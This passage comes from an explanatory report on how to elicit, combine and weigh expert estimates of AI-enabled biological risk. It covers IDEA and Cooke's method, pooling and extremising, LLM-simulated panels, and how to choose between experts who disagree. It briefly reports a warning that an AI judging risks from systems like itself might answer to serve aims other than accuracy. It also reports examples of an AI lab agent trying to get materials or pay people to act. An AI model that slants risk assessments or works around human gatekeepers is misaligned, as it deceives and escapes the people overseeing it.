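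Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from averaging, which needs no discussion. When a group's estimate changed, it became more accurate only 52% of the time. The study didn't compare IDEA with an ordinary meeting or with revising answers without feedback, so it can't show that IDEA works better than either. IDEA's developers have used it in biosecurity and intelligence analysis, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose it for AI risks including biological weapons, but have so far tested their method only on cyberattacks.

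Cooke's method takes more work per question. In the clinical-trial example, the organisers wanted estimates of five quantities and added ten seed questions. Each expert gave five numbers per question, or 75 in total, and 50 of those served only to test the expert. The elicitation took place on one day, but good seed questions are hard to write, especially about biological risk from AI, where few outcomes are known. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) adds that the scoring often gives all the weight to a few experts or even one.

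In the reef paper, Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies as evidence that weighting experts by performance can improve a group's answers. This evidence supports using seed questions, but it isn't a comparison of Cooke's interviews with an ordinary meeting.

IDEA is probably the best starting point for most panels on AI-enabled biological risk, because members from different fields are likely to misunderstand each other. Delphi is better if members work for rival companies or for each other and wouldn't speak openly. Cooke's method is worth the extra effort when the organiser has good seed questions, such as questions about the results of unpublished laboratory trials. An organiser can also add a few seed questions to an IDEA elicitation and decide later whether to use them to weight members' judgements.

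### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose a panel using IDEA has to answer this question: if 100 novices like those in the Active Site trial repeated it with a listed set of 2026 models, how many would complete all three core tasks? Each member privately answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best estimate?
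4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes people consider why the answer might be unusually low or high before they give a best estimate. Panel members also choose their own confidence level, because this reduces overconfidence compared with asking everyone for a fixed 80% range.

The analyst then converts the ranges to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%, so that members can compare them. If L is the lowest number, U the highest, B the best estimate, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new limits are

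lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

For example, an invented virologist answers 10, 40, 25 and 60%. The 80% range runs from 25 − 15 × 80/60 = 5 to 25 + 15 × 80/60 = 45. This is a rough conversion, and members can correct it in the second round. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Member | First best estimate | First 80% range | Second best estimate | Second 80% range |
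|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 25 | 5–45 | 12 | 4–25 |
| AI evaluator | 40 | 20–60 | 15 | 8–30 |
| Biosecurity specialist | 8 | 4–16 | 8 | 4–16 |
| Superforecaster | 7 | 3–15 | 10 | 3–22 |
| Teacher of practical courses | 5 | 1–17 | 5 | 1–17 |
| Average | 17 | 6.6–30.6 | 10 | 4–22 |

The facilitator asks what could make the number very high or very low. Members learn that the AI evaluator thought completing any one of the tasks would count, and that the virologist was picturing graduate students. The organiser now shares the 2025 results, in which four of 77 novices with LLMs succeeded. The AI evaluator points out that newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that misled those novices. Members then answer again in private. They don't have to agree, and the report should show every final estimate alongside the average.

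Panel members estimating the probability of a single event, such as an epidemic in 2028, give only a lowest, highest and best estimate, because asking people how confident they are in a probability tends to confuse them.

Discussion can make a large difference when someone has made a simple mistake. One group in the reef study predicted the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one member estimated 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After three members revised their estimates, the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. But the first-round median would already have been 0.5 or less, so much of the improvement came from undoing one extreme answer's effect on the average.

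### Learning or conformity

When panelists' estimates move closer together, as they did in Parry and colleagues' panel after the novice trial, the reason may be shared evidence or just a wish to fit in.

The size and direction of a change can help show whether a panel member learned something or only wanted to fit in. In the invented example, the virologist and the AI evaluator both moved past the first-round average of 17, to 12 and 15. They had probably learned something, because someone who only wanted to fit in would more likely have stopped near 17. The superforecaster's move from 7 to 10 is harder to interpret, because it was towards the average. Asking everyone who changes an estimate to name the fact or argument responsible helps. "I had misread the question" is a good reason, but "the others were higher" isn't, unless the member can explain what the others know.

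In a larger panel, the organiser can test whether estimates converge because of new evidence or conformity by randomly assigning members to three groups. The first group sees the new evidence without anyone's estimates, the second sees the estimates without the evidence, and a control group answers again without seeing either. If answers converge as much in the second group as in the first, conformity is a likely explanation. A small panel can do something similar by sharing evidence first on half the questions and estimates first on the other half.

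Seed questions provide another check. If members' answers to them converge without getting closer to the truth, agreement on the real questions deserves little extra confidence. The reef study found little sign of conformity. Participants changed their best estimate on a median of three of 13 questions, and about two-thirds of those changes improved the estimate. Members of a panel on AI and bioweapons may feel more pressure to conform, since their views can affect their reputations and funding.

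### Simulated experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, some researchers now ask LLMs to play the experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of an LLM different professional roles and put them through Delphi rounds, with another LLM summarising their answers. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The questions were about cybersecurity and melting ice sheets, not biology.

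Some of these tests had known answers. The LLM-simulated experts saw how well various AI systems had done on cybersecurity tests and estimated the score of a system left out of the data. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average and correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and tests, the correlations within each type of task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the LLMs had relied heavily on what they knew about the named systems. No comparable past results exist for biological attacks.

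The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Other tests compared the simulated experts with human ones. Two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of LLMs of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points. But the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6, and nobody knows which panel was right. Both LLMs estimated that melting ice would raise sea levels by about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' estimate of 120.

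An LLM could agree perfectly with human experts and still be inaccurate. If it had reproduced the virologists' forecasts for the novice trial, it would have overestimated the novices as much as they did. LLMs also learn from text that experts write, so they may repeat the experts' mistakes. Jackson and colleagues also warn that an AI system would be judging the dangers of systems like itself, and that a more capable one might give answers that serve an aim other than accuracy. Their co-author Malcolm Murray led the work that proposes LLMs as estimators, so the warning doesn't come only from opponents of the idea.

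A simulated panel is also less diverse than its job titles suggest. In a study of ransomware, different roles played by the same LLM differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while different LLMs playing the same role differed by 4.8. After the summaries circulated, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between LLMs was still 4.4. Five simulated specialists running on one LLM therefore provide closer to one opinion than five, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

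Simulated experts are already useful for testing questions before a human panel sees them. In the ransomware study, most of them misread a question that asked for the average payment among victims who paid. They started from an average that included victims who paid nothing. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning and reworded the question, after which GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding such a problem this way takes far less effort than finding it after 20 specialists have answered.

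LLMs could be given a larger role if they accurately predict results that nobody has published yet. ForecastBench already compares people and AI systems on forecasting questions, but Jackson and colleagues note that it hasn't covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. The next laboratory trial would be a good test, since LLMs could answer the same questions as the human panel before anyone knows the results. Until LLMs have a track record on such questions, the organiser should report their estimates separately and leave them out of the panel's average.

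## Combining many answers into one estimate

Once a panel has answered, an analyst has to turn its answers into a figure that a decision-maker can use. For a rare event, the choice of method can change the decision. Suppose five panelists give these yearly probabilities of a large human-caused epidemic:

0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%

These are invented numbers, but the forecasters on Parry and colleagues' panel disagreed about as widely.

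### Three averages of the same answers

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by five | 1.28% |
| Median | Put the probabilities in order and take the middle one | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert to odds, multiply, take the fifth root and convert back | 0.24% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p). A probability of 5% therefore means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. For n panelists with odds o₁ to oₙ, the geometric mean is

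O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the combined probability is O / (1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so researchers also call this method log-odds pooling.

The best method depends on how panelists' errors are distributed. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the mean works best if everyone is estimating the same true probability and their errors average out to zero. Errors are unlikely to average out this way for a rare event. If the true probability is 0.3%, nobody can be more than 0.3 percentage points too low, but someone can easily be five points too high, which pulls the mean up. The median assumes only that panelists are as likely to be too high as too low. The geometric mean of odds assumes that errors balance out as ratios, so that a panelist is as likely to be ten times too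 high as ten times too low.

The methods also differ in which answers affect them most. If the most worried panelist said 2% instead of 5%, the mean would fall from 1.28% to 0.68%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall only from 0.24% to 0.20%. If the least worried panelist said 1 in 2 million instead of 1 in 20,000, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 0.10%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else said. Organisers who use this method therefore have to set a lowest permitted answer, and their choice can affect the result.

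Averaging the limits of experts' ranges is convenient but can also mislead. Suppose one expert expects 1 to 3 novices to complete a task and another expects 11 to 13. Averaging their limits gives 6 to 8, a range in which neither expects the answer to fall. Averaging their probability distributions gives a range of about 1 to 13, which covers both experts' ranges. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging limits tends to produce overconfident forecasts. In 18 of 33 expert studies, forecasts combined this way failed a standard test of whether the true values fell inside the ranges as often as they should. The range of 4 to 22 for the previous section's invented IDEA panel came from averaging limits, so it is probably too narrow.

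### When the highest answers matter

A judge who is unsure how large a risk is should average the possible values, and the same reasoning applies to a panel when calculating an expected loss. If a decision-maker thinks each of the five panelists is equally likely to be right about the risk, the overall probability is the mean of their answers. The 5% answer accounts for 78% of that mean, so dropping it as an outlier would remove most of the expected loss.

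The choice of method for combining estimates can decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose an epidemic would cause $1 trillion in damage and a programme costing $4 billion a year would halve the chance of one. Using the mean, the programme prevents $6.4 billion of expected damage a year, which is more than it costs. Using the median it prevents $1.5 billion, and using the geometric mean of odds it prevents $1.2 billion, both less than it costs.

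However, a single panelist can change the mean a lot. If the most worried panelist answered 50% instead of 5%, the mean would rise above 10%. The analyst should therefore find out why the highest answer is so high before relying on the mean. If the panelist misread the question, the answer needs correcting. If the panelist has a serious argument that the others can't refute, even a small chance that it is right matters, because a 5% estimate given a weight of one in twenty adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk, almost as much as the panel's median.

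Jackson and colleagues point out that different uses of a risk estimate need different kinds of evidence. Setting a safety threshold may call for a cautious upper estimate, while a rougher estimate may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first. For a panel on AI-enabled biological risk, it makes sense to report the median as the typical opinion, use the mean to calculate expected losses, and include every individual answer.

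### Extremising

Satopää and colleagues doubt that panelists are all making imperfect measurements of one true probability. They think people disagree mainly because they have, or use, different information. A group can then know more than any of its members, and the average of their answers will be too cautious. Extremising is a correction for this that moves the combined probability away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

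t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the combined probability and a sets the strength of the correction. If a is 1, nothing changes. If it is above 1, the result moves towards 0% or 100%.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate the idea with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is two-headed. The odds start at 1 to 1 and double with each flip that lands heads, so a forecaster who sees one such flip should say 2/3. If both forecasters saw the same flip, the combined answer should stay at 2/3. If each saw a different flip land heads, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the combined answer should be 4/5. Extremising 2/3 with a = 2 gives 4/5. But both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so we can't tell from their answers alone whether extremising is correct.

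Baron and colleagues give two reasons why it often helps. One is the problem with the mean described above, since errors near 0% or 100% have more room to go towards the middle. The other is that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. The second reason also applies to the median. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament with almost 2,000 participants, Baron and colleagues looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score on 80 questions with two possible outcomes:

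| Forecasters, by self-rated expertise | Combined forecast | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These improvements are substantial, but they would be somewhat smaller on new questions because Baron and colleagues chose each value after seeing the outcomes. They have also found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it is appropriate to make forecasts less extreme, a correction called anti-extremising.

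Using the tournament's values for a rare catastrophe would be a serious mistake. With a = 1.78, the invented panel's median of 0.3% would fall to about 0.003%, more than 90 times lower. The formula assumes that someone with no information would answer 50%, which may be reasonable for an election with two candidates but not for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* states more precisely that a combined forecast should move away from the prior probability, which is the probability before considering the panelists' particular evidence.

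For example, suppose the prior probability is 0.1% a year and two panelists have separate pieces of evidence that each triple the odds. Each panelist estimates 0.3%. Their evidence together multiplies the odds by nine, so the combined probability should be about 0.9%. Extremising 0.3% away from 50% with a = 2 would instead lower the estimate to 0.0009%, about 1,000 times too low.

Panelists judging AI-enabled biological risk also share much of their evidence. Most will have read about the same laboratory trial and the same test scores, and the discussion in an IDEA elicitation is meant to share what only one member knew. After that, five similar answers are not five separate pieces of evidence. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that extremising requires someone to choose a value for *a*, and there is no record of similar catastrophes from which to choose it. It is safer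 not to extremise estimates of catastrophic risk. The method is more useful for nearer-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a test by June, if the same forecasters have already answered many similar questions.

### Cooke's performance weights

The methods so far give every panelist the same formal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. In the version below, experts answer each question with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

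Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. It starts with a calibration score, which measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages:

D = 2N × the sum of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) over the four ranges

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in a range, and pᵢ is the share that should have. An empty range adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

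| Where the true value fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| D | | 0.89 | 24.4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.00002 |

Expert A's results were close to what a well-calibrated expert would produce. Expert B's estimates were far too low, and six of the ten true values exceeded an upper limit that should have held 95% of the time.

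An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also calculates an information score. The analyst chooses an interval that covers all the experts' answers to a question, with a margin at each end. If rᵢ is the share of that interval taken up by one of an expert's four ranges, and the analyst treats every value in the interval as equally likely beforehand, the information score is

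I = the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ) over the four ranges

averaged across the questions. Suppose the interval is always 0 to 100. If A always answers 10, 30 and 70, A's information score is 0.29. If B always answers 10, 15 and 20, B's score is 1.80, about six times as high.

Each expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score if the calibration score reaches a cut-off; otherwise it is zero. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of the two scores on the seed questions. Cooke includes the cut-off so that, in the long run, experts do best by stating what they believe.

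Without a cut-off, A's weight would be about 0.24 and B's about 0.00004. After the analyst divides each weight by their sum, A has more than 99.9% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Any cut-off above 0.00002 would remove B.

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' answers to the real question. If A put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and B put it at 5%, equal weights would give 2.55%. Cooke's weights would give about 0.1%, roughly 25 times lower, because of how A and B answered ten questions about other things. Weighting the experts this way improves the forecast only if their performance on those questions predicts how well they judge the risk of an epidemic.

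### Does weighting work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When they calculated and tested the weights on the same seed questions, performance weights scored higher in 32 studies. This favors performance weights, so they also calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over all possible splits. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would happen about once in 1,000 times.

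This is good evidence, but narrow ranges improve a forecast's score on the test. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. A decision-maker who mainly fears an unexpectedly bad outcome may prefer the equally weighted forecast, which is wider and better calibrated.

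The results also vary between studies. In the study closest to this subject, 12 experts estimated how people respond to different doses of agents that bioterrorists might use. Performance weights scored 0.41 on the 12 seed questions and equal weights scored 0.10. Performance weights also scored higher on questions left out of the weighting. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the questions used to set them, 0.61 to 0.36, but lower on the questions left out.

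In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the objection that led to these tests. He asked how well the method performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Other researchers then used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies, but none in a later analysis of 40.

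Cooke (2013) replied in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it gives extra weight to whoever was wrong about the removed question. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both get the same weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert seems more accurate and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail.

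Cooke is right about this bias, and tests that remove several questions at once have been more favourable. Cooke reports an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 62 studies, in which performance weights did better in 45. Colson and Cooke add that, in the same research, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions. This is reassuring because giving a narrower range doesn't make a median more accurate. But all these tests set the weights using some seed questions and check them on others. They can't show that the weights work for the quantities the studies were meant to estimate, because the true values of those quantities rarely become known.

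The weights are also unreliable when there are few seed questions. Cooke compared a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. He calculated that the overconfident expert would get the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% of the time with ten.

### Seed questions for biological risk

Good seed questions need answers that the panelists don't know and can't look up. Several kinds could be useful here:

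| Seed question | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When will an AI model reach a given score on a virology test? | Knowledge of AI progress | Some AI specialists may have seen unpublished results |
| How many novices succeeded in an unpublished laboratory trial? | Knowledge of practical skill and how much AI adds to it | Such trials are rare |
| How many laboratory accidents will a regulator report next year? | Knowledge of laboratory safety | The count depends on reporting rules, and accidents aren't attacks |
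| How many people will be in hospital at the peak of the next influenza season? | Knowledge of how diseases spread | Influenza seasons are natural and much more regular than attacks |

Ten questions from one source, such as the Active Site trial, may provide much less evidence about an expert than ten independent questions. Cooke's calibration score counts every miss as independent, so one mistake about that source would lower the expert's score repeatedly. Taking two or three questions from each of several sources would be fairer.

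Skill may not carry over even between closely related questions. Hoyt and colleagues asked public-health specialists two questions about the same influenza season in Pennsylvania. When asked what share of cases would come from H3 viruses, which often cause more severe illness, the specialists gave a 25% probability to the range that contained the true share, while a computer model gave it 6%. When asked about peak hospitalisations, the specialists did slightly worse than the model. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, but whether the specialists or the model ranked higher depended on the question.

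Skill at forecasting the results of a laboratory trial is even less likely to carry over to forecasting a catastrophe. The forecasters who did best on Parry and colleagues' seed questions still disagreed widely about the risk of a large outbreak, so they can't all have been accurate about that risk.

Seed questions also rarely test whether someone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Adding questions about other rare events would help only if there were very many of them. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen. If none do, an expert who gave each event a 1-in-10,000 chance would look slightly more accurate than one who gave the correct probability.

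Performance weights are therefore most defensible for the part of the risk that the seed questions resemble, such as how many novices would succeed with newer models. Equal weights are better for judging attackers' intentions until someone finds good seed questions about them. The analyst should also publish the equally weighted result so that readers can see how much the seed questions changed the estimate.

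### When not to combine

Sometimes a panel's answers form two groups with a gap between them. In Righetti's survey on whether an epidemic-capable design already existed, some of the disagreement came from people reading the question differently, so the first step is to check for that. If the groups understood the question in the same way but have different explanations of what causes the risk, combining their answers hides the most useful thing the panel has found. Here is an invented panel of ten:

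| | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.005%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.03% | 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% |
| Median | 0.01% | 2% |
| Main reason | Hardly anyone who could start an epidemic wants to | Many people want to, and only a lack of skill stops them |
| Evidence that would change their minds | Signs that more skilled people are planning attacks | A new trial in which novices still fail with the latest models |

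The mean is 1.2%, the median about 0.5% and the geometric mean of odds 0.17%. The median and the geometric mean fall in the gap between the two groups, where there are no answers. The median is also unstable. It would have been 0.03% if one member of the higher group had missed the meeting, and 1% if one member of the lower group had.

A report on this panel should give the two groups separately, with the spread within each and the reasons for their answers. It should also say which fields the members come from, in case the division is between professions. A decision-maker can then check whether a policy makes sense on both views. Restricting what chatbots say about biology could look well worth doing to the group with higher estimates and almost pointless to the group with lower ones. Better disease surveillance might appeal to both, because it also helps against natural outbreaks. Jackson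 and colleagues make a similar point about risk models. Two models can give very different estimates of damage but still rank the safeguards in the same order, so the decision may not depend on which estimate is right.

If a budget calculation needs a single number, the analyst should state how much weight each group gets. If the two medians are averaged with a weight of 80% on the lower group, the risk is about 0.4%; with a weight of 20%, it is 1.6%. The number of panelists in each group is a poor basis for the weights because it depends on whom the organiser happened to invite.

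## Choosing between experts who disagree

Most people who need a view on AI-enabled biological risk will never have a panel to question. They read in one newspaper that AI could help someone kill millions of people and in another that a scientist finds this absurd, and both articles quote people with good qualifications. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how someone who can't follow the technical arguments can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He thought it was sometimes possible and listed five kinds of evidence that could help:

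- the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to make them, which include degrees and academic posts
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A reader who knows no virology can often tell whether an expert has answered the other side's main objection, though not whether a claim about viruses is true. Goldman warned that this test can mislead, because a quick, smooth reply may only show that the expert is good at debating.

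He thought track records might be the best evidence of the five. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. A forecast of an AI-enabled epidemic is harder to check, but forecasts of test scores and laboratory trials have produced some measured track records. Few of the scientists journalists quote on this subject seem to have such a record.

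### When five experts count as one

Goldman argues that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false, so the number of experts on each side can be a poor guide to which side is right.

Suppose a reader thinks a risk is equally likely to be low or high, and that a scientist will call it low 70% of the time if it is low and 40% of the time if it is high. If one scientist calls it low, the odds that it is low become 0.7/0.4, or 1.75 to 1. If five scientists reach that view independently, the odds become 1.75⁵, or about 16 to 1. But if four of the five would repeat whatever the other one said, the odds are still 1.75 to 1.

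Experts are usually only partly independent of one another, because they read the same papers but might still notice a colleague's mistake. For example, the computational biologist Claus Wilke argues that deadlier viruses generally spread less easily, in extracts published by Belshaw in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. The epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou make the same argument in the article that Portside republished. Their agreement is decent evidence that the argument is standard biology, but it doesn't give a reader two separate reasons to think an attack unlikely.

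People on the worried side also share sources. NDTV Profit's *Threat Actors Tried Using Claude AI To Make Bioweapons* says senior staff "corroborated" the warning about human extinction that Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic. Its example is Evan Hubinger, who worked at the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence, so his agreement isn't independent corroboration.

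A reader can count one opinion twice when it is attributed to two experts. *Anthropic Park 2*, by the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, credits Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, with a passage about being "very, very worried". The physician Céline Gounder (2026) used almost the same words as a heading in *Anthropic report*, so the passage is probably hers.

Wain-Hobson also noticed that in the journal *Science*'s coverage of Anthropic's September misuse report, people from security and public health tended to see danger while academics tended to play it down. If he is right, the balance of opinion in a news story depends partly on which experts the journalist interviewed.

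### Can non-experts apply these tests?

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that ordinary people with web access can judge which scientists to trust. Her criteria are expertise, honesty and what she calls epistemic responsibility. People can check whether a scientist does research in the relevant field, has a conflict of interest, misrepresents opponents, or repeats refuted claims instead of answering criticism.

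Anderson's main example was climate change, where non-experts can find out what most climate researchers think with a short search. Her tests are harder to use on AI-enabled biological risk, because there is no settled consensus, the question spans several fields, and many well-qualified people are on each side.

A more general objection is that people misread the signs of expertise. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans profiles of fictional scientists with strong credentials and varied which side of a controversy each scientist took. People were more likely to regard a scientist as a trustworthy expert when the scientist's position suited their own cultural values. Someone can therefore apply Anderson's tests conscientiously and still end up trusting whoever they already agreed with. One defence is to ask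 of each sign, "Would I accept this if the person had said the opposite?"

Readers may also lack the information they need to compare experts. El Destape, an Argentine news site, introduces David Bellamy only as a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, so a reader might dismiss him as an AI specialist with opinions about biology. But Kaelber, who disagrees with Bellamy, says Bellamy has experience designing synthetic viruses. This is particularly good evidence of his expertise because it comes from an opponent.

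Experts' interests are easy to find, but it is also easy to give them too much weight. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID response, has warned about dangerous uses of biotechnology and founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026). His company could benefit from public worry, but he may have founded it because he was already worried. Wilke develops AI systems for designing proteins, so strict controls on such tools could hinder his work. These interests suggest which way each man might err, but they don't show that either has.

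### What the scientists said in autumn 2026

Experts' own statements are the best basis for comparison, because summaries tend to drop qualifications. According to the Greek news site Dnews, the virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments in Anthropic's report were basic research. Wain-Hobson shortened this to "just basic research".

Some of the statements below are in the speaker's own words. Wilke's come from extracts in Belshaw, Jason Kaelber's from his own article, those of Steph Guerra of RAND from comments to Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), and Dario Amodei's from an essay quoted in Transformer. Others come from translated summaries, which are less reliable on exact wording. Enikos, a Greek news site, summarises what Drew Endy told the New York Times, and El Destape summarises the views of Bellamy, Jason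 Kelly and François Balloux, whose name it misspells.

| Speaker | Claim | Question it answers | Less able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endy, synthetic biologist | Chatbots have had a fairly limited net effect on risk so far, but specialised biology models could change that | How much do present chatbots add? | How many people want to attack |
| Bellamy, AI researcher with virus-design experience | AI speeds up the search for information, but attackers still need materials, equipment and skill | Do present chatbots remove the main obstacle? | Attackers' motives |
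| Kelly, of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks | An AI system directing a laboratory couldn't take control, because staff refused to give it materials | Could an AI system act without people's cooperation? | What malicious people would do |
| Balloux, biologist | Biological weapons are hard to aim and to organise, so attackers have better options | Would attackers choose biology? | How terrorists make decisions |
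| Wilke, computational biologist | AI-designed agents might cause some harm, but attacks that kill millions aren't a concern for a few decades | How severe could an attack be, and when? | Attackers' motives and the general pace of AI |
| Kaelber, bioengineer who studies how viruses change hosts | Moderately skilled people can use AI to alter existing viruses, but AI can't invent wholly new ones | What do present design tools add? | Attackers' motives |
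| Guerra, biosecurity policy specialist | AI is advancing fast in biology, but most dangerous thresholds are still ahead | How dangerous are present systems of all kinds? | When AI will reach those thresholds |
| Amodei, AI executive trained in biophysics | Powerful AI could help malicious people of average ability kill millions, and help experts do even more damage | What could future AI do for individuals? | How many such people exist |

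### Disagreements that disappear

Endy and Amodei could both be right, even though they sound like opponents, because Endy is describing present chatbots and Amodei is worried about more powerful AI. According to Enikos, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says a chatbot offers a malicious user far more than a web search because the user can keep asking it to solve new problems. Inglesby is describing how good the help is and Endy is describing how much it has changed the overall risk, so they may disagree less than they seem to. A much better tool may change the risk very little if hardly anyone wants to misuse it or if users still get stuck in the laboratory.

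Kelly's example concerns an AI system pursuing its own goals, which is outside AI-enabled biological risk as defined here. A researcher at the Institute for Progress told El Destape that an AI could pay someone to do the work, which is a fair reply to Kelly. But neither claim helps much in judging the risk from a person who uses a chatbot and is willing to handle the materials.

Some disagreements disappear when readers distinguish lone attackers from states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis of nine layers of defence, apparently the one Guerra led. The analysis suggests that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter other states. Someone who says chatbot safeguards are useful and someone who says they won't stop a state weapons programme may therefore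 both be right.

Even Wilke and Kaelber agree about more than Kaelber's criticism suggests. Kaelber accuses Wilke and Bellamy of a "dismissiveness" that leaves society vulnerable, but Wilke allows that an AI-designed agent could do some harm, which he compares to a bombing that kills "a couple hundred to a couple thousand people". He and Kaelber both doubt that AI can invent an unprecedented supervirus, and both recommend preparing for pandemics generally. They disagree about how much a small team could achieve by altering existing viruses.

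### Disagreements that remain

Wilke thinks that the trade-off between how deadly a virus is and how easily it spreads limits what an attacker could make, and that nobody has done the basic science needed to get round it. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist with a PhD in biostatistical machine learning, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that people "can do worse than nature". He compares biology to materials science, where engineers have made materials stronger than any found in nature.

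Wilke has the stronger argument for now. Engineers can break a new material in a machine and try again the next day, but nobody can find out how well a virus spreads among people without an outbreak. Moulange's analogy does show that the worst natural disease isn't necessarily the worst possible one. Jetelina and Dillavou take a middle position, that the trade-off is very hard but not impossible to overcome.

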